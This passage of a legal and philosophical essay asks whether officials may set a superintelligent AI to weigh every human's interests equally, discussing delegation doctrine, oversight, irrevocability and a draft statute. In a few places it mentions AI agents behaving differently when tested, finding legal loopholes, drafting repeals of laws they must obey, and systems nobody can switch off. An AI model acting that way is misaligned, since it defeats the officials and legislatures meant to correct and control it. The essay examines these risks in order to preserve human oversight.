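The philosopher Nils Holtug (2011), in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, objects that Miller demands equality within a nation but only a sufficient minimum for outsiders, and so shows too little concern for the world's worse off. A family just above the minimum could remain far poorer than any citizen and have no further claim. Holtug also defends the familiar argument that nobody chooses her nationality, so it is too arbitrary a basis for unequal prospects. Miller replied in a text that one website confusingly titles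 *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*. He thinks the argument about nationality begs the question, because an unchosen relationship, such as a child's with her parents, can still create duties.

Holtug and Miller also disagree about whether any culturally neutral measure could show when people around the world are equally well off. Miller doubts it and finds "welfare" unhelpful. The formula for W requires such a measure.

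Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, gives a different reason for partiality. He thinks we have humanitarian duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights anywhere in the world, but that demands for economic equality arise only among people who share a state, because the state forces its laws on them and claims to act in their name. So a poor American can ask Washington why laws that she must obey, and supposedly helped make, leave her so far behind, but a Malawian can't ask this in the same way.

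Nagel's view gives taxpayers a better argument than the fact that they paid. If the government forces a cleaner in Ohio to help fund a system and claims to act for her, she can demand a fair share of what the system produces. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, dispute Nagel's claim that justice needs a strong state. They use examples such as the World Trade Organization to explore what people might owe one another beyond humanitarian relief.

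### Compatriots and lifeguards

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) begins by observing that a state may treat its own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. It may conscript its citizens and tax their income when they live abroad, but it may not do this to foreigners living abroad. It may let a factory pollute its citizens' air, but not the air across the border. One explanation is that citizens belong to a club whose members share burdens for the sake of shared benefits.

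But states, unlike clubs, don't base benefits solely on contributions. They often deny full benefits to guest workers who have contributed for years, and they rightly support citizens with severe disabilities who will never contribute as much as they receive. The complaint that equal weighting wrongs the people who paid has the same problem. If paying for the system created a claim to its benefits, foreign taxpayers would share in them, while a citizen too poor or ill to pay tax would get nothing. Few citizens who make this complaint would accept that result.

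Goodin thinks that duties to compatriots are general duties, divided among states for convenience. If a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach, a hundred rescuers would get in each other's way, so the lifeguard goes in. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a little of every doctor's time. Likewise, each state looks after its own citizens because that is usually the best way to look after everyone.

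On this view, a government may push hard for its own citizens' interests only if everyone else has a competent protector too. People whose state can't or won't protect them, such as refugees, become the responsibility of all states together. If a state has too few resources to care for all its people, other states should help it, or the world should change which state is responsible for whom. Goodin believed the present assignment of responsibility works so badly that it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

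### Helping foreigners or weighing them equally

The table gives each position's likely answer in the two versions of the example.

| Position | Bed nets for people at risk of malaria | Shorter commutes in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the national interest may count | A | A |
| A state may always follow the national interest | A or B | A or B |
| Buchanan | B, if it protects basic rights at a reasonable cost | A allowed |
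| Locke and Rawls, as Arvan reads them | B, if the need is extreme or basic rights are at stake | A allowed |
| David Miller | B only if others have failed these people and justice at home allows it | A |
| Nagel | B, if the suffering is severe enough | A allowed |
| Goodin | B, if their own state can't protect them | A |
| Equal weighting | B | B |

Only equal weighting requires B for the commuters. Most of the others would fit more easily with an instruction that gave foreigners' interests two weights, a high one for threats to basic rights and a much lower one for everything else. Such an instruction could greatly help the world's poorest people without asking citizens to give up a refund to benefit foreign commuters.

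Few people defend equal weighting, even among cosmopolitans, who think that everyone's interests matter wherever they live. In *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge (2002) agrees with David Miller that strong cosmopolitanism leaves implausibly little room for special duties and that the weak form is hardly distinctive. He defends positions in between.

### If one system could serve everyone

Goodin favored dividing up responsibility partly because specialization has benefits and there are limits on how much information anyone can handle. Those reasons would weaken if one state had a superintelligence. A system that could attend to every patient in a hospital at once wouldn't need to divide them among doctors. But Goodin also thought that some people need an advocate of their own, and that reason still seems to apply, because a system that counted a farmer in Bangladesh as one person among eight billion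 would not be arguing her case.

Even if the old assignment became wasteful, an official couldn't replace it on her own. Goodin treats reallocation as "an issue to be taken up at another level, and in another forum." A lifeguard who thinks the next beach needs her more should ask whoever sets the schedule, though she may still help a swimmer nobody else is watching. By the same reasoning, the secretary could use the system to help people without a working government, but she couldn't release herself from her responsibility for Americans.

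How much partiality toward compatriots is defensible probably depends on what the system does. An instructed system that helped one government with its budget and defence would be that government's tool, and the reasons for favouring compatriots would apply to it much as they apply to a treasury. An autonomous sovereign system that set the terms of trade and settled disputes between states would be closer to a world government. David Miller's argument from national responsibility would then lose much of its force, because nations would no longer control the decisions for which he holds them responsible.

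Nagel's argument would also change, because foreigners would have to live under the system's decisions, and officials who had given them no vote could hardly use that as a reason to owe them less. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (Miklosi, 2016) traces Nagel's position to the idea that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Officials who set such a system to w = 0.1 would be responsible for much of the inequality that followed. The citizens who paid for the system could fairly ask for their money back, perhaps with a good return, but paying for it wouldn't entitle each of them to ten times the weight of anyone else who had to live under it.

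## May officials hand decisions over their citizens to an AI system?

A humanity-wide mandate could have a lawful aim and still be unlawful because a machine carries it out. Choosing whose interests count is legally separate from transferring the power to decide, and officials could do either without the other. For example, Congress could order a committee of doctors to share out a vaccine with every human weighted equally, and the tax agency could let an AI decide which Americans to audit. Foreigners would fare very differently under an autonomous system set to w = 0.1 than under one set to w = 1. Under either setting, citizens could complain that they elected people to govern them and a machine would be governing instead.

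### What Congress has to settle itself

Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not give that power away. It may, however, let agencies work out how to apply a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In the leading recent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Kagan wrote for six justices that Congress must make clear both the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress has to give more guidance when it grants wider power.

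The case was about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural and poor Americans, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay a share of their revenue into the fund. That share was 25.2% in early 2022, and the statute sets no maximum. Consumers' Research sued, arguing that the lack of a maximum let the FCC tax as it pleased. The Court disagreed because Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, said who should benefit, and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

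This is a lenient test. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down a statute for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. Even so, a statute that said only "weigh all humans equally" would be hard to defend. Its policy and beneficiaries are clear enough, but it sets no boundaries. A judge couldn't tell from those words whether the system may set tax rates, close hospitals or move troops, since any of these might raise W.

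The precision of w = 1 doesn't help much. Kagan discussed an imaginary law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, a limit so far above the programme's cost that it would restrain nobody. Setting w = 1 likewise leaves open what counts as a gain and what the system may do to produce one. Someone also has to choose η, which sets the extra weight on poor people's dollars. If Congress leaves that choice to the engineers or the system, it lets them decide much of the policy.

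A court would very probably uphold a narrower statute. Congress might, for example, tell the health department to distribute up to 200 million surplus doses of a tuberculosis vaccine a year to prevent the most deaths, whatever the patients' nationality. A court could check whether the department had complied. Adding "in the public interest" to a vague statute would achieve less, because judges read that phrase in light of the statute's purposes. In a national security act, it would mean something close to national security.

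What the system decides also matters. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, thought the limit on delegation plays a smaller part in foreign policy and national security, where the President has his own constitutional powers. Congress could probably leave him wide discretion over how an AI divides foreign aid, but it would have less freedom to let the same AI decide who gets a hospital bed in Texas. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that lower courts may now develop the idea that larger powers need more guidance, and a superintelligence would be an obvious case for applying it.

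### Clear permission for large decisions

If the secretary has only her original statute on national security and competitiveness, she must contend with the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and vague wording is not enough. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2023 to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

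The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that those two words, separated by 16 others in the statute, were not enough to support the power the government claimed.

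But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, led by Kavanaugh, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs in this way. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress in peacetime, but left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

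This split could give the secretary some reassurance while her system only advised on missile defence. If it began to direct trade or medicine inside the United States, three justices would want clear words from Congress, and three others would ask whether "national security" is an ordinary way to describe the welfare of humanity. She would probably struggle to find five votes on the Court that decided the tariff case.

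### Who may advise and who must decide

A federal agency can't always delegate a power Congress gave it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court considered an FCC order that let state regulators decide when phone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors. The court presumed that officials may delegate to subordinates, but held that they may delegate to outsiders, even state governments, only if Congress has affirmatively allowed it. The judges worried that the public wouldn't know whom to hold responsible, and that outsiders might not share the agency's "national vision and perspective". An AI designed to give everyone's interests equal weight (w = 1) would not have that national perspective.

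It is unclear whether an AI counts as an outsider. It looks more like an outside body if a private company supplies it and can alter it remotely. A system that a department owns and runs on its own computers looks more like equipment, and using equipment such as a spreadsheet is not considered delegating power.

The second half of *Consumers' Research* shows how much outside help is lawful. A private non-profit company runs the phone fund from day to day and estimates its costs each quarter. The FCC appoints the company's board and reviews its figures. The company may not make policy, and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. The challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted the estimates. Kagan replied that this did not matter, because the estimates could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

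This precedent is very generous to an instructed system, perhaps too generous. Read literally, it would treat an official as the one deciding even if she approved 4,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, with about seven seconds for each. But the company in that case was adding up revenues and forecasting costs under detailed rules. A system that ranked patients by how much they stood to gain would be making judgments that people bitterly dispute, so a court could reasonably require more than an official's signature.

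The person who signs must also be properly appointed. Under the Appointments Clause of Article II, anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law in a continuing office is an officer of the United States. The President appoints officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser ones. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an investment adviser won a new hearing because SEC staff had appointed the judge in his case. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an officer nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate must have the final word on patent judges' rulings, which no superior in the executive branch could then review. It gave the director of the patent office power to review them. There is no procedure for appointing software, so a human officer has to hold the authority and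 be able to overrule the system's recommendations.

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, makes the best-known case that machines can fit within these rules. A learning algorithm needs a goal that someone has stated mathematically, so officials can hardly run one without a principle to guide it. It also has no business interests of its own, unlike the coal producers whom Congress let set wages and hours for their competitors, an arrangement the Supreme Court struck down in 1936.

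Their argument works well for the software they had in mind. It assumes that people choose the goal, check the results and can step in. A mathematical goal written by an engineer also satisfies the Constitution only if Congress's own instructions support it. Human supervision is harder to assume when a system is far more capable than its supervisors. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) points out that AI agents often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently. He also expects superintelligent agents to be able to break the law in ways that people can't readily detect. An officer who signs such a system's proposals holds the legal authority but may have little control over what she approves.

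### British, German and Australian answers

In 1943 a company called Carltona challenged the British government's wartime requisition of its food factory because a civil servant had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that a minister can't personally take every decision the law gives him, so a responsible official's decision counts as his own. The minister answers for that decision in Parliament, including for choosing the wrong official to make it.

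This *Carltona* principle depends on the decision-maker being someone the minister can instruct and discipline, so it would be hard to extend to a machine. Parliament apparently preferred not to rely on it. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make certain benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. A minister who wanted an AI to decide other questions would be wise to ask Parliament for a similar clause.

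A second British rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means closing their minds in advance. British Oxygen spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and applied for an investment grant. The government refused because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, holding that officials may follow a policy only if they remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. In the same year, in *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, the High Court quashed a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission to dig gravel on certain farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected.

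British law is stricter on this point than *Consumers' Research*. A British minister whose policy was to accept whatever the AI recommended would repeat the mistake in *Lavender*, even if he signed every decision himself. He could adopt w = 1 as a policy if a statute allowed it, but he would still have to consider a patient's argument that her case was different. An AI could help by flagging unusual cases, though he would be relying on it to notice them.

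Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgment. Calculating a fixed fee may qualify. Weighing a German's interests against a Bangladeshi's is almost entirely a matter of judgment, so under the general rule a German official would have to make that decision herself. The Bundestag could pass a special statute allowing an AI to decide, but that statute would have to satisfy the Basic Law's requirement that all state authority derive from the people.

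An Australian case shows what can happen when nobody has settled whether a machine's output is a decision. In 2014 a tax officer entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to settle Mr Pintarich's tax debt for about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded the interest as well, and said the officer had never decided to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that automation was changing how governments make decisions.

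Under the majority's rule, a farmer couldn't rely on an autonomous AI's promise of compensation, and if the AI refused her claim, the government might argue that there was no decision for her to challenge. Australia's parliament has avoided this problem in areas such as migration by providing that a computer's decision counts as the minister's.

### Two systems under the same rules

Most of the difficulties go away if Congress has clearly authorized an agency to use w = 1 for a defined job, such as distributing the tuberculosis vaccine, and the agency uses an instructed system. A Senate-confirmed officer makes the decisions, and the system only recommends. The officer or Congress chooses η and the measure of benefit, because those are policy choices. When the instructions are unclear, the system refers the question to the officer, just as the company that runs the phone fund must refer questions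 to the FCC.

An official should avoid a rule that treats silence as consent. The FCC's regulations deem its quarterly rate approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days, but the Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures before publishing the rate. That reasoning would not cover an AI's recommendation that took effect merely because nobody had read it in time.

An autonomous sovereign system fails most of these tests if officials set it up on their own authority. It acts without an officer's approval, and the secretary's existing statute doesn't clearly allow her to create it. A new statute could grant the missing permission, but it would not make the system an officer or give it boundaries a court could apply. In Britain, Parliament could probably authorize the whole arrangement, since courts there don't set aside Acts for delegating too much.

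An official who switches on an AI system with an open-ended goal seems to hand later decisions over to it. Supporters might answer that switching the system on is itself a human decision, and that everything afterwards merely carries it out. An officer who fires a missile also sets in motion an order that nobody can take back, but he knows roughly what the missile will do. An official who switches on a system to serve humanity for the next fifty years doesn't know what it will decide about taxes, hospitals or war.

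### An instruction that nobody can withdraw

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court explained why Congress need not vote on each action the executive takes under a statute. The statute limits the executive, courts can review those actions, and Congress can change or entirely revoke the authority it gave. Kavanaugh quoted this passage in *Consumers' Research*. If nobody can recall an AI system, Congress has lost the power to revoke its authority, and statutory limits and court review work only as long as the system complies.

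Roberts raised a milder version of the problem in *Learning Resources*. On the government's reading of the emergency law, Congress could have stopped the tariffs only with enough votes to override a presidential veto, and he treated this as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted such a power. The problem would be worse with an AI system that could not be recalled, because no majority, however large, could stop it.

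Elections and annual budgets also assume that later officials can revise earlier decisions. U.S. voters choose a new House of Representatives every two years, and the Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for longer than two years at a time, so each new House can refuse to renew the money. It would lose that power over an AI system that could fund itself. In 2015, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a tax law that conflicted with an earlier treaty, reasoning that democracy is rule for a limited time and later legislatures must therefore be able to revise what earlier ones enacted.

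Governments often do things that a later legislature can't undo, such as selling land, demolishing buildings and granting colonies independence. Switching on an autonomous sovereign system differs from selling land because the government gives up part of its power to govern, and the system goes on using that power over people who weren't born when officials made the choice. *Stone v. Mississippi*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a legislature sign away the power of governing, is about the closest American precedent.

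The best argument for an irrevocable instruction is diplomatic. Other countries have little reason to trust a promise of w = 1 if the next Congress can change it to 0.3, and the secretary hoped equal weighting would earn their trust. But a state that removed the off switch to reassure foreigners would also be asking them to trust that its engineers had made no serious mistake, since foreigners would be stuck with the results of any mistake too.

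Hastings-Woodhouse thinks losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so her design for a government AI project keeps open the option of abandoning the project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block new training and wider permissions for the system. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

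Even these arrangements could weaken in practice. If an instructed system gradually took over the scheduling of hospitals, power stations and ports, and the people who used to do that work retired, officials would still have the legal right to switch it off but might not dare to. A statute requiring the government to keep trained staff and run regular trials without the system would help keep that right usable.

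### When the goal conflicts with a statute

As a safeguard, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should be built to be loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law, including at least the core of constitutional and criminal law. Human officials and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with AI systems that obeyed every order would lose that protection.

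A system built this way might refuse the humanity-wide mandate. If the secretary ordered w = 1 without statutory authority, a law-following AI would decline and explain why. That refusal could come well before any court ruled on the order.

Even if the mandate is lawful, it will sometimes conflict with other laws. Suppose a statute reserves the first 300 million doses of a new vaccine for people in the United States. A system at w = 1 calculates that sending 100 million of them abroad would save 200,000 foreign lives but lead to 20,000 more American deaths. Its designers could include a penalty for disobedience in the calculation of W, but then the system would break the law whenever enough lives were at stake. Or they could make the law a fixed limit, so that the system distributes the doses as the statute requires and reports to Congress, which can amend the statute, that sending them abroad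 would save a net 180,000 lives.

A state official can lawfully order only the fixed limit, because her instruction ranks below an Act of Congress. If Congress enacted the mandate as well, judges would try to reconcile the two statutes, and the specific rule about doses would normally prevail over the general goal. This may disappoint supporters of equal weighting, because the system would weigh everyone equally only where Congress had left it free to. If Congress passed enough statutes like the one on doses, foreigners would in practice count for much less than citizens, even though nobody had changed w.

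Obeying the letter of a statute might not be enough either. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who expects that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people never imagined. If the doses are for people in the United States, an AI told to seek maximum W legally might fly foreigners in for the injection. Kolt would prefer agents that treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct, an attitude he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and that respect a rule's purpose. He leaves open whether anyone can build them.

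It is also unclear whose law the system should follow. An AI that serves all of humanity would act in nearly 200 countries whose laws conflict. One government may demand medical records that another forbids anyone to disclose. If the system obeyed only American law, American legislators would control a machine meant to belong equally to everyone. If it tried to obey every country's law, any government could forbid it to help that country's people.

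Kolt also raises the difficulty that AI systems are starting to help write the law. Officials in a Brazilian city have already used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. A system at w = 1 that also drafted bills for Congress could fully obey the vaccine statute this year and include its repeal in a bill it drafts next year. Members of Congress would still have to vote for the repeal, so they would need to notice it and understand what it did, preferably with advice from someone other than the system that wrote it.

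## What statute or constitutional amendment would make the mandate lawful?

The secretary's main problem is that nobody with the power to authorize w = 1 has done so. The President could give her a little of that authority, and Congress could give her most of the rest. A constitutional amendment would go further still, but far more people would have to agree to it. Each of these steps is also harder for opponents to reverse than the one before.

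| Rung | What it permits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | w = 1 wherever existing statutes leave officials a choice | The next President can revoke it, and it brings no money or new powers |
| Appropriation with a stated purpose | Building and running the system for that purpose | The money runs out, and other statutes still apply |
| Authorizing statute | New powers, an office to use them, and rules for conflicts with other statutes | Later legislatures can repeal it or refuse money, and citizens keep their constitutional rights |
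| Constitutional amendment | Protection from ordinary majorities and, if it is drafted that way, changes to citizens' rights | Another amendment can undo it, and officials may neglect it |

### An order or a budget line

An executive order is the quickest option. The President could direct every agency to weigh foreigners equally wherever a statute leaves the choice open, for example between two missile-defense designs. But the order can't override a choice Congress has made. Judges now rely on Justice Jackson's concurrence in the steel seizure case more than on the majority opinion. Jackson thought a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his act, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. If Congress has funded a system for national security, the President's power to order that it be run for humanity is uncertain at best.

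An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

Congress could instead appropriate $5 billion "for an artificial intelligence system that gives equal weight to the interests of every human being". That would satisfy the purpose rule, because equal weighting would be part of what the money is for. But the appropriation wouldn't change any other statute. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress had kept funding the dam after it learned about the fish, but the Court refused to treat the money as permission to break the Act. The next year, Congress expressly exempted the dam in another spending bill. Without a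 similar exemption, the AI system would have to obey a statute that reserved vaccine doses for people in the United States.

### American statutes that mention humankind

Congress has already named humanity as a beneficiary in the statute behind a large federal programme. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act*, at 51 U.S.C. § 20102(a), makes it national policy that space programmes should serve peaceful ends, "for the benefit of all humankind". Subsection (b) bases their funding instead on "the general welfare and security of the United States", and it leaves weapons and military operations in space to the Defense Department. NASA's work must contribute to at least one objective on a list that includes preserving America's role as a leader in space technology, so a mission that did only that would comply.

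Congress justified even the asteroid-tracking programme, which protects people wherever they live, by citing the general welfare and security of the United States, according to the text in FindLaw's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*. In November 1969, four months after the first Moon landing, Congress required astronauts on missions funded entirely by the United States to plant the American flag, and no other, on the Moon.

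No court appears to have stopped a NASA project for doing too little for foreigners, and it is hard to see how one could, because a declaration of what space activities "should" be for gives judges no test to apply. The statute lets officials consider everyone's interests, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give them or what to do when the interests of humankind and the United States conflict.

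The Atomic Energy Act puts defense above the general welfare when the two conflict. According to the text on govinfo, atomic energy must contribute as much as possible to the general welfare, "subject at all times to the paramount objective" of contributing as much as possible to "the common defense and security". A drafter could borrow this construction and require equal weighting subject at all times to national defense, which would set w = 1 for medicine and exempt missiles. This version would probably be much easier to pass than an unconditional mandate.

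An older example is the Smithsonian Institution. James Smithson, an English chemist, left the United States about half a million dollars to found it in Washington "for the increase and diffusion of knowledge among men". Senator John C. Calhoun thought that Congress had no power to accept the gift, but Congress accepted it in 1836 and created the institution ten years later. Its beneficiaries aren't limited by nationality. Under a clause reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Right of repeal*, Congress may change or repeal the charter, but "no contract or individual right" acquired under it may be impaired. The original fund was a gift, however, so no taxpayer could complain of having paid for it.

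### Wales, Switzerland and China

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives Welsh public bodies seven goals. One is "a globally responsible Wales", meaning a nation that, when it does anything to improve its own well-being, "takes account of whether" this "may make a positive contribution to global well-being". This is a narrow duty to consider. It applies only when Wales is acting to improve its own well-being, and section 2 defines sustainable development as improving the well-being of Wales. Read literally, the goal doesn't mention harm abroad. A Welsh health board could consider whether its plan would help Bangladeshis, conclude that it wouldn't, and go ahead.

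The Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Essentials Guide* (2024) calls the goals a "legally-binding common purpose". Parents tested this in 2019, when Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. They argued that the council had neglected the goal of cohesive communities. Mrs Justice Lambert refused to let the case proceed. She thought the Act's target was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational", as the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reported, and that judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. She also found that the council had complied. 11KBW (2019), the chambers of the barristers who acted for the council, described the hearing as a renewed application for permission, so the decision is a weak precedent.

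*Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (Stokes and Smyth, 2024) disputes that the Act is merely aspirational. Smyth later told the Senedd (Welsh Parliament) Equality and Social Justice Committee that courts could probably enforce some of the Act's procedural duties, such as the duty to take official guidance into account. The committee's report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), explains that a Future Generations Commissioner can investigate public bodies, which must respond to his recommendations but needn't follow them. Commissioners have used their power to investigate twice in ten years. The minister responsible called the lack of individual rights an "intentional policy choice". The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner go to court.

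Its witnesses also warned against giving a watchdog too much power. Israel abolished its commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation, after a single term. Foreigners, like future generations, can't vote, so they would be just as badly placed to defend such an office.

Article 54 of the Swiss constitution makes a stronger commitment on paper. In the English text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Bundesverfassung*, the federation must safeguard "the independence of Switzerland and its welfare" and in particular "assist in the alleviation of need and poverty in the world". This requires some help for foreigners, but only for those in need, and it specifies no amount. Swiss courts must also apply federal statutes that conflict with the constitution. In December 2024 the Swiss parliament cut 110 million francs from the 2025 budget for international cooperation, and the government then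 decided to end its bilateral development programmes in Albania, Bangladesh and Zambia by the end of 2028.

China amended its constitution in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to two. A sentence on foreign policy in the preamble now commits the country to working to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", as translated in NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018). The same amendment added the "great rejuvenation for the Chinese nation" as a national goal and required officials to swear allegiance to the constitution in public. Chinese officials, like German ministers, therefore swear to a text whose commitments extend beyond the nation. But NPC Observer notes that Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has any legal force. *Breaching the Taboo?* (Stone Sweet, Bu and Zhuo, 2023) explains that judges are not allowed to enforce the constitution directly anyway. A shared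 future is also compatible with almost any value of w, because people can share a future very unequally.

Even if Congress copied one of these provisions word for word, it would not authorize the secretary's order. The provisions would let her consider foreigners, and the Swiss one would require her to help some of them.

### A draft statute

A statute that did authorize equal weighting would have to be more precise. For the tuberculosis vaccine, it might contain these six sections:

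1. The System serves every living human being, whatever their nationality or place of residence.
2. When the System recommends who should receive doses, it gives a year of healthy life the same weight whoever would live it.
3. Congress appropriates $2 billion a year for five years to run the System and to buy and distribute up to 200 million doses a year.
4. A Director, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, approves or rejects each recommendation. The Comptroller General may inspect and test the System at any time. A government or health service that loses doses because the Director departs from section 2 may sue.
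5. The System obeys the Constitution and all other statutes. If another statute prevents a distribution that section 2 favors, the Director reports the difference to Congress.
6. Congress may amend or repeal this Act and may order the Director to switch off the System. Repeal does not cancel contracts that the Director has already made.

Section 2 counts health, so nobody has to choose η to decide how much a rich person's dollar counts. Counting healthy years rather than lives is still a choice. It gives a child with sixty healthy years ahead of her six times the weight of a pensioner with ten, although each is one person. If Congress would rather count lives, it has to specify that. A broader statute that covered income or jobs would also need a value for η.

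Oversight is the hardest part to draft. The obvious plaintiff is the Comptroller General, who can already sue over withheld money. But Congress can remove him, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A President could challenge any new power to enforce section 2 on that ground. An inspector inside the executive branch would avoid this objection, but the President might fire him. Section 4 therefore relies on people abroad who would notice missing doses. They have no constitutional right to the doses, but Congress can create a statutory one, and a health ministry that lost a shipment could show a court a concrete injury.

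Section 5 requires the system to comply with other statutes. Supporters of the mandate might prefer to let the system distribute the doses "notwithstanding any other provision of law" instead. Congress often uses that phrase, and it would be fairly safe here because it would cover only the doses that section 3 pays for. In a statute covering everything a superintelligence might do, the same words would suspend much of the U.S. Code.

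Congress should also begin the statute with findings that controlling tuberculosis abroad protects Americans, because courts defer to Congress's view of what serves the general welfare. The findings should stay out of section 2. If section 2 included them, an official who stopped believing them could argue that w should fall.

### What a later legislature can undo

Opponents could win the next election and repeal the statute. Supporters might try to prevent this by adding a seventh section under which only a two-thirds majority could lower w. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) quotes the traditional rule that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". It argues for abandoning this rule, but the Supreme Court seems to treat the rule as an axiom.

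Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on a blog about the law of Congress, explains why a provision meant to bind future majorities must also prevent its own repeal to have any effect. If an ordinary majority could repeal the seventh section, one bill could repeal it and lower w at the same time. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), conclude that a clause that prevents its own repeal would work as a constitutional amendment, which the Constitution permits only under Article V.

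Britain tried something similar in 2011, when Parliament passed an Act requiring two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to most early elections. In 2019 Boris Johnson failed three times to get two-thirds. Parliament then set an election date by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority.

A milder clause might provide that no later law changes w unless it names the mandate. In a 2005 opinion that Notice & Comment quotes, Justice Scalia thought that Congress needn't use any such "magical password", because a later statute prevails over an earlier one if the two plainly conflict. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) took a similar view in *Dorsey v. United States*. An 1871 law kept old penalties in force for old crimes unless Congress expressly provided otherwise, but the Court applied a new law's lighter crack cocaine penalties to some earlier offenders, even though the new law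 had no such express words.

Courts can still be slow to find that a later statute conflicts with an earlier one. Zhao (2024) compares some statutes to a resolution to stop eating meat, which is worth making only if you don't reconsider it at every meal. Zhao proposes that judges presume Congress hasn't repealed such statutes by implication. In a 2002 case about a greengrocer who sold bananas by the pound, an English judge similarly held that Parliament can repeal a "constitutional" statute only by clear words. Such a rule could help a mandate survive a later Act that conflicts with it by oversight, but not a deliberate repeal.

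Some statutes last because repealing them becomes politically unthinkable. *A Republic of Statutes*, by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, describes how this happens, and *Superstatutory Entrenchment* summarizes their view that such statutes come out of long and broad public deliberation. American old-age pensions, for example, built up support because tens of millions of voters receive them. Equal weighting would mostly benefit people who can't vote in American elections, so it would need another source of support.

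Congress can't guarantee future money either. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years and began drawing his pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party, and stopped his payments under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop the payments, because his contributions gave him no property right that prevented Congress from changing his benefits. A Malawian patient who had paid nothing would have an even weaker claim to next year's vaccine.

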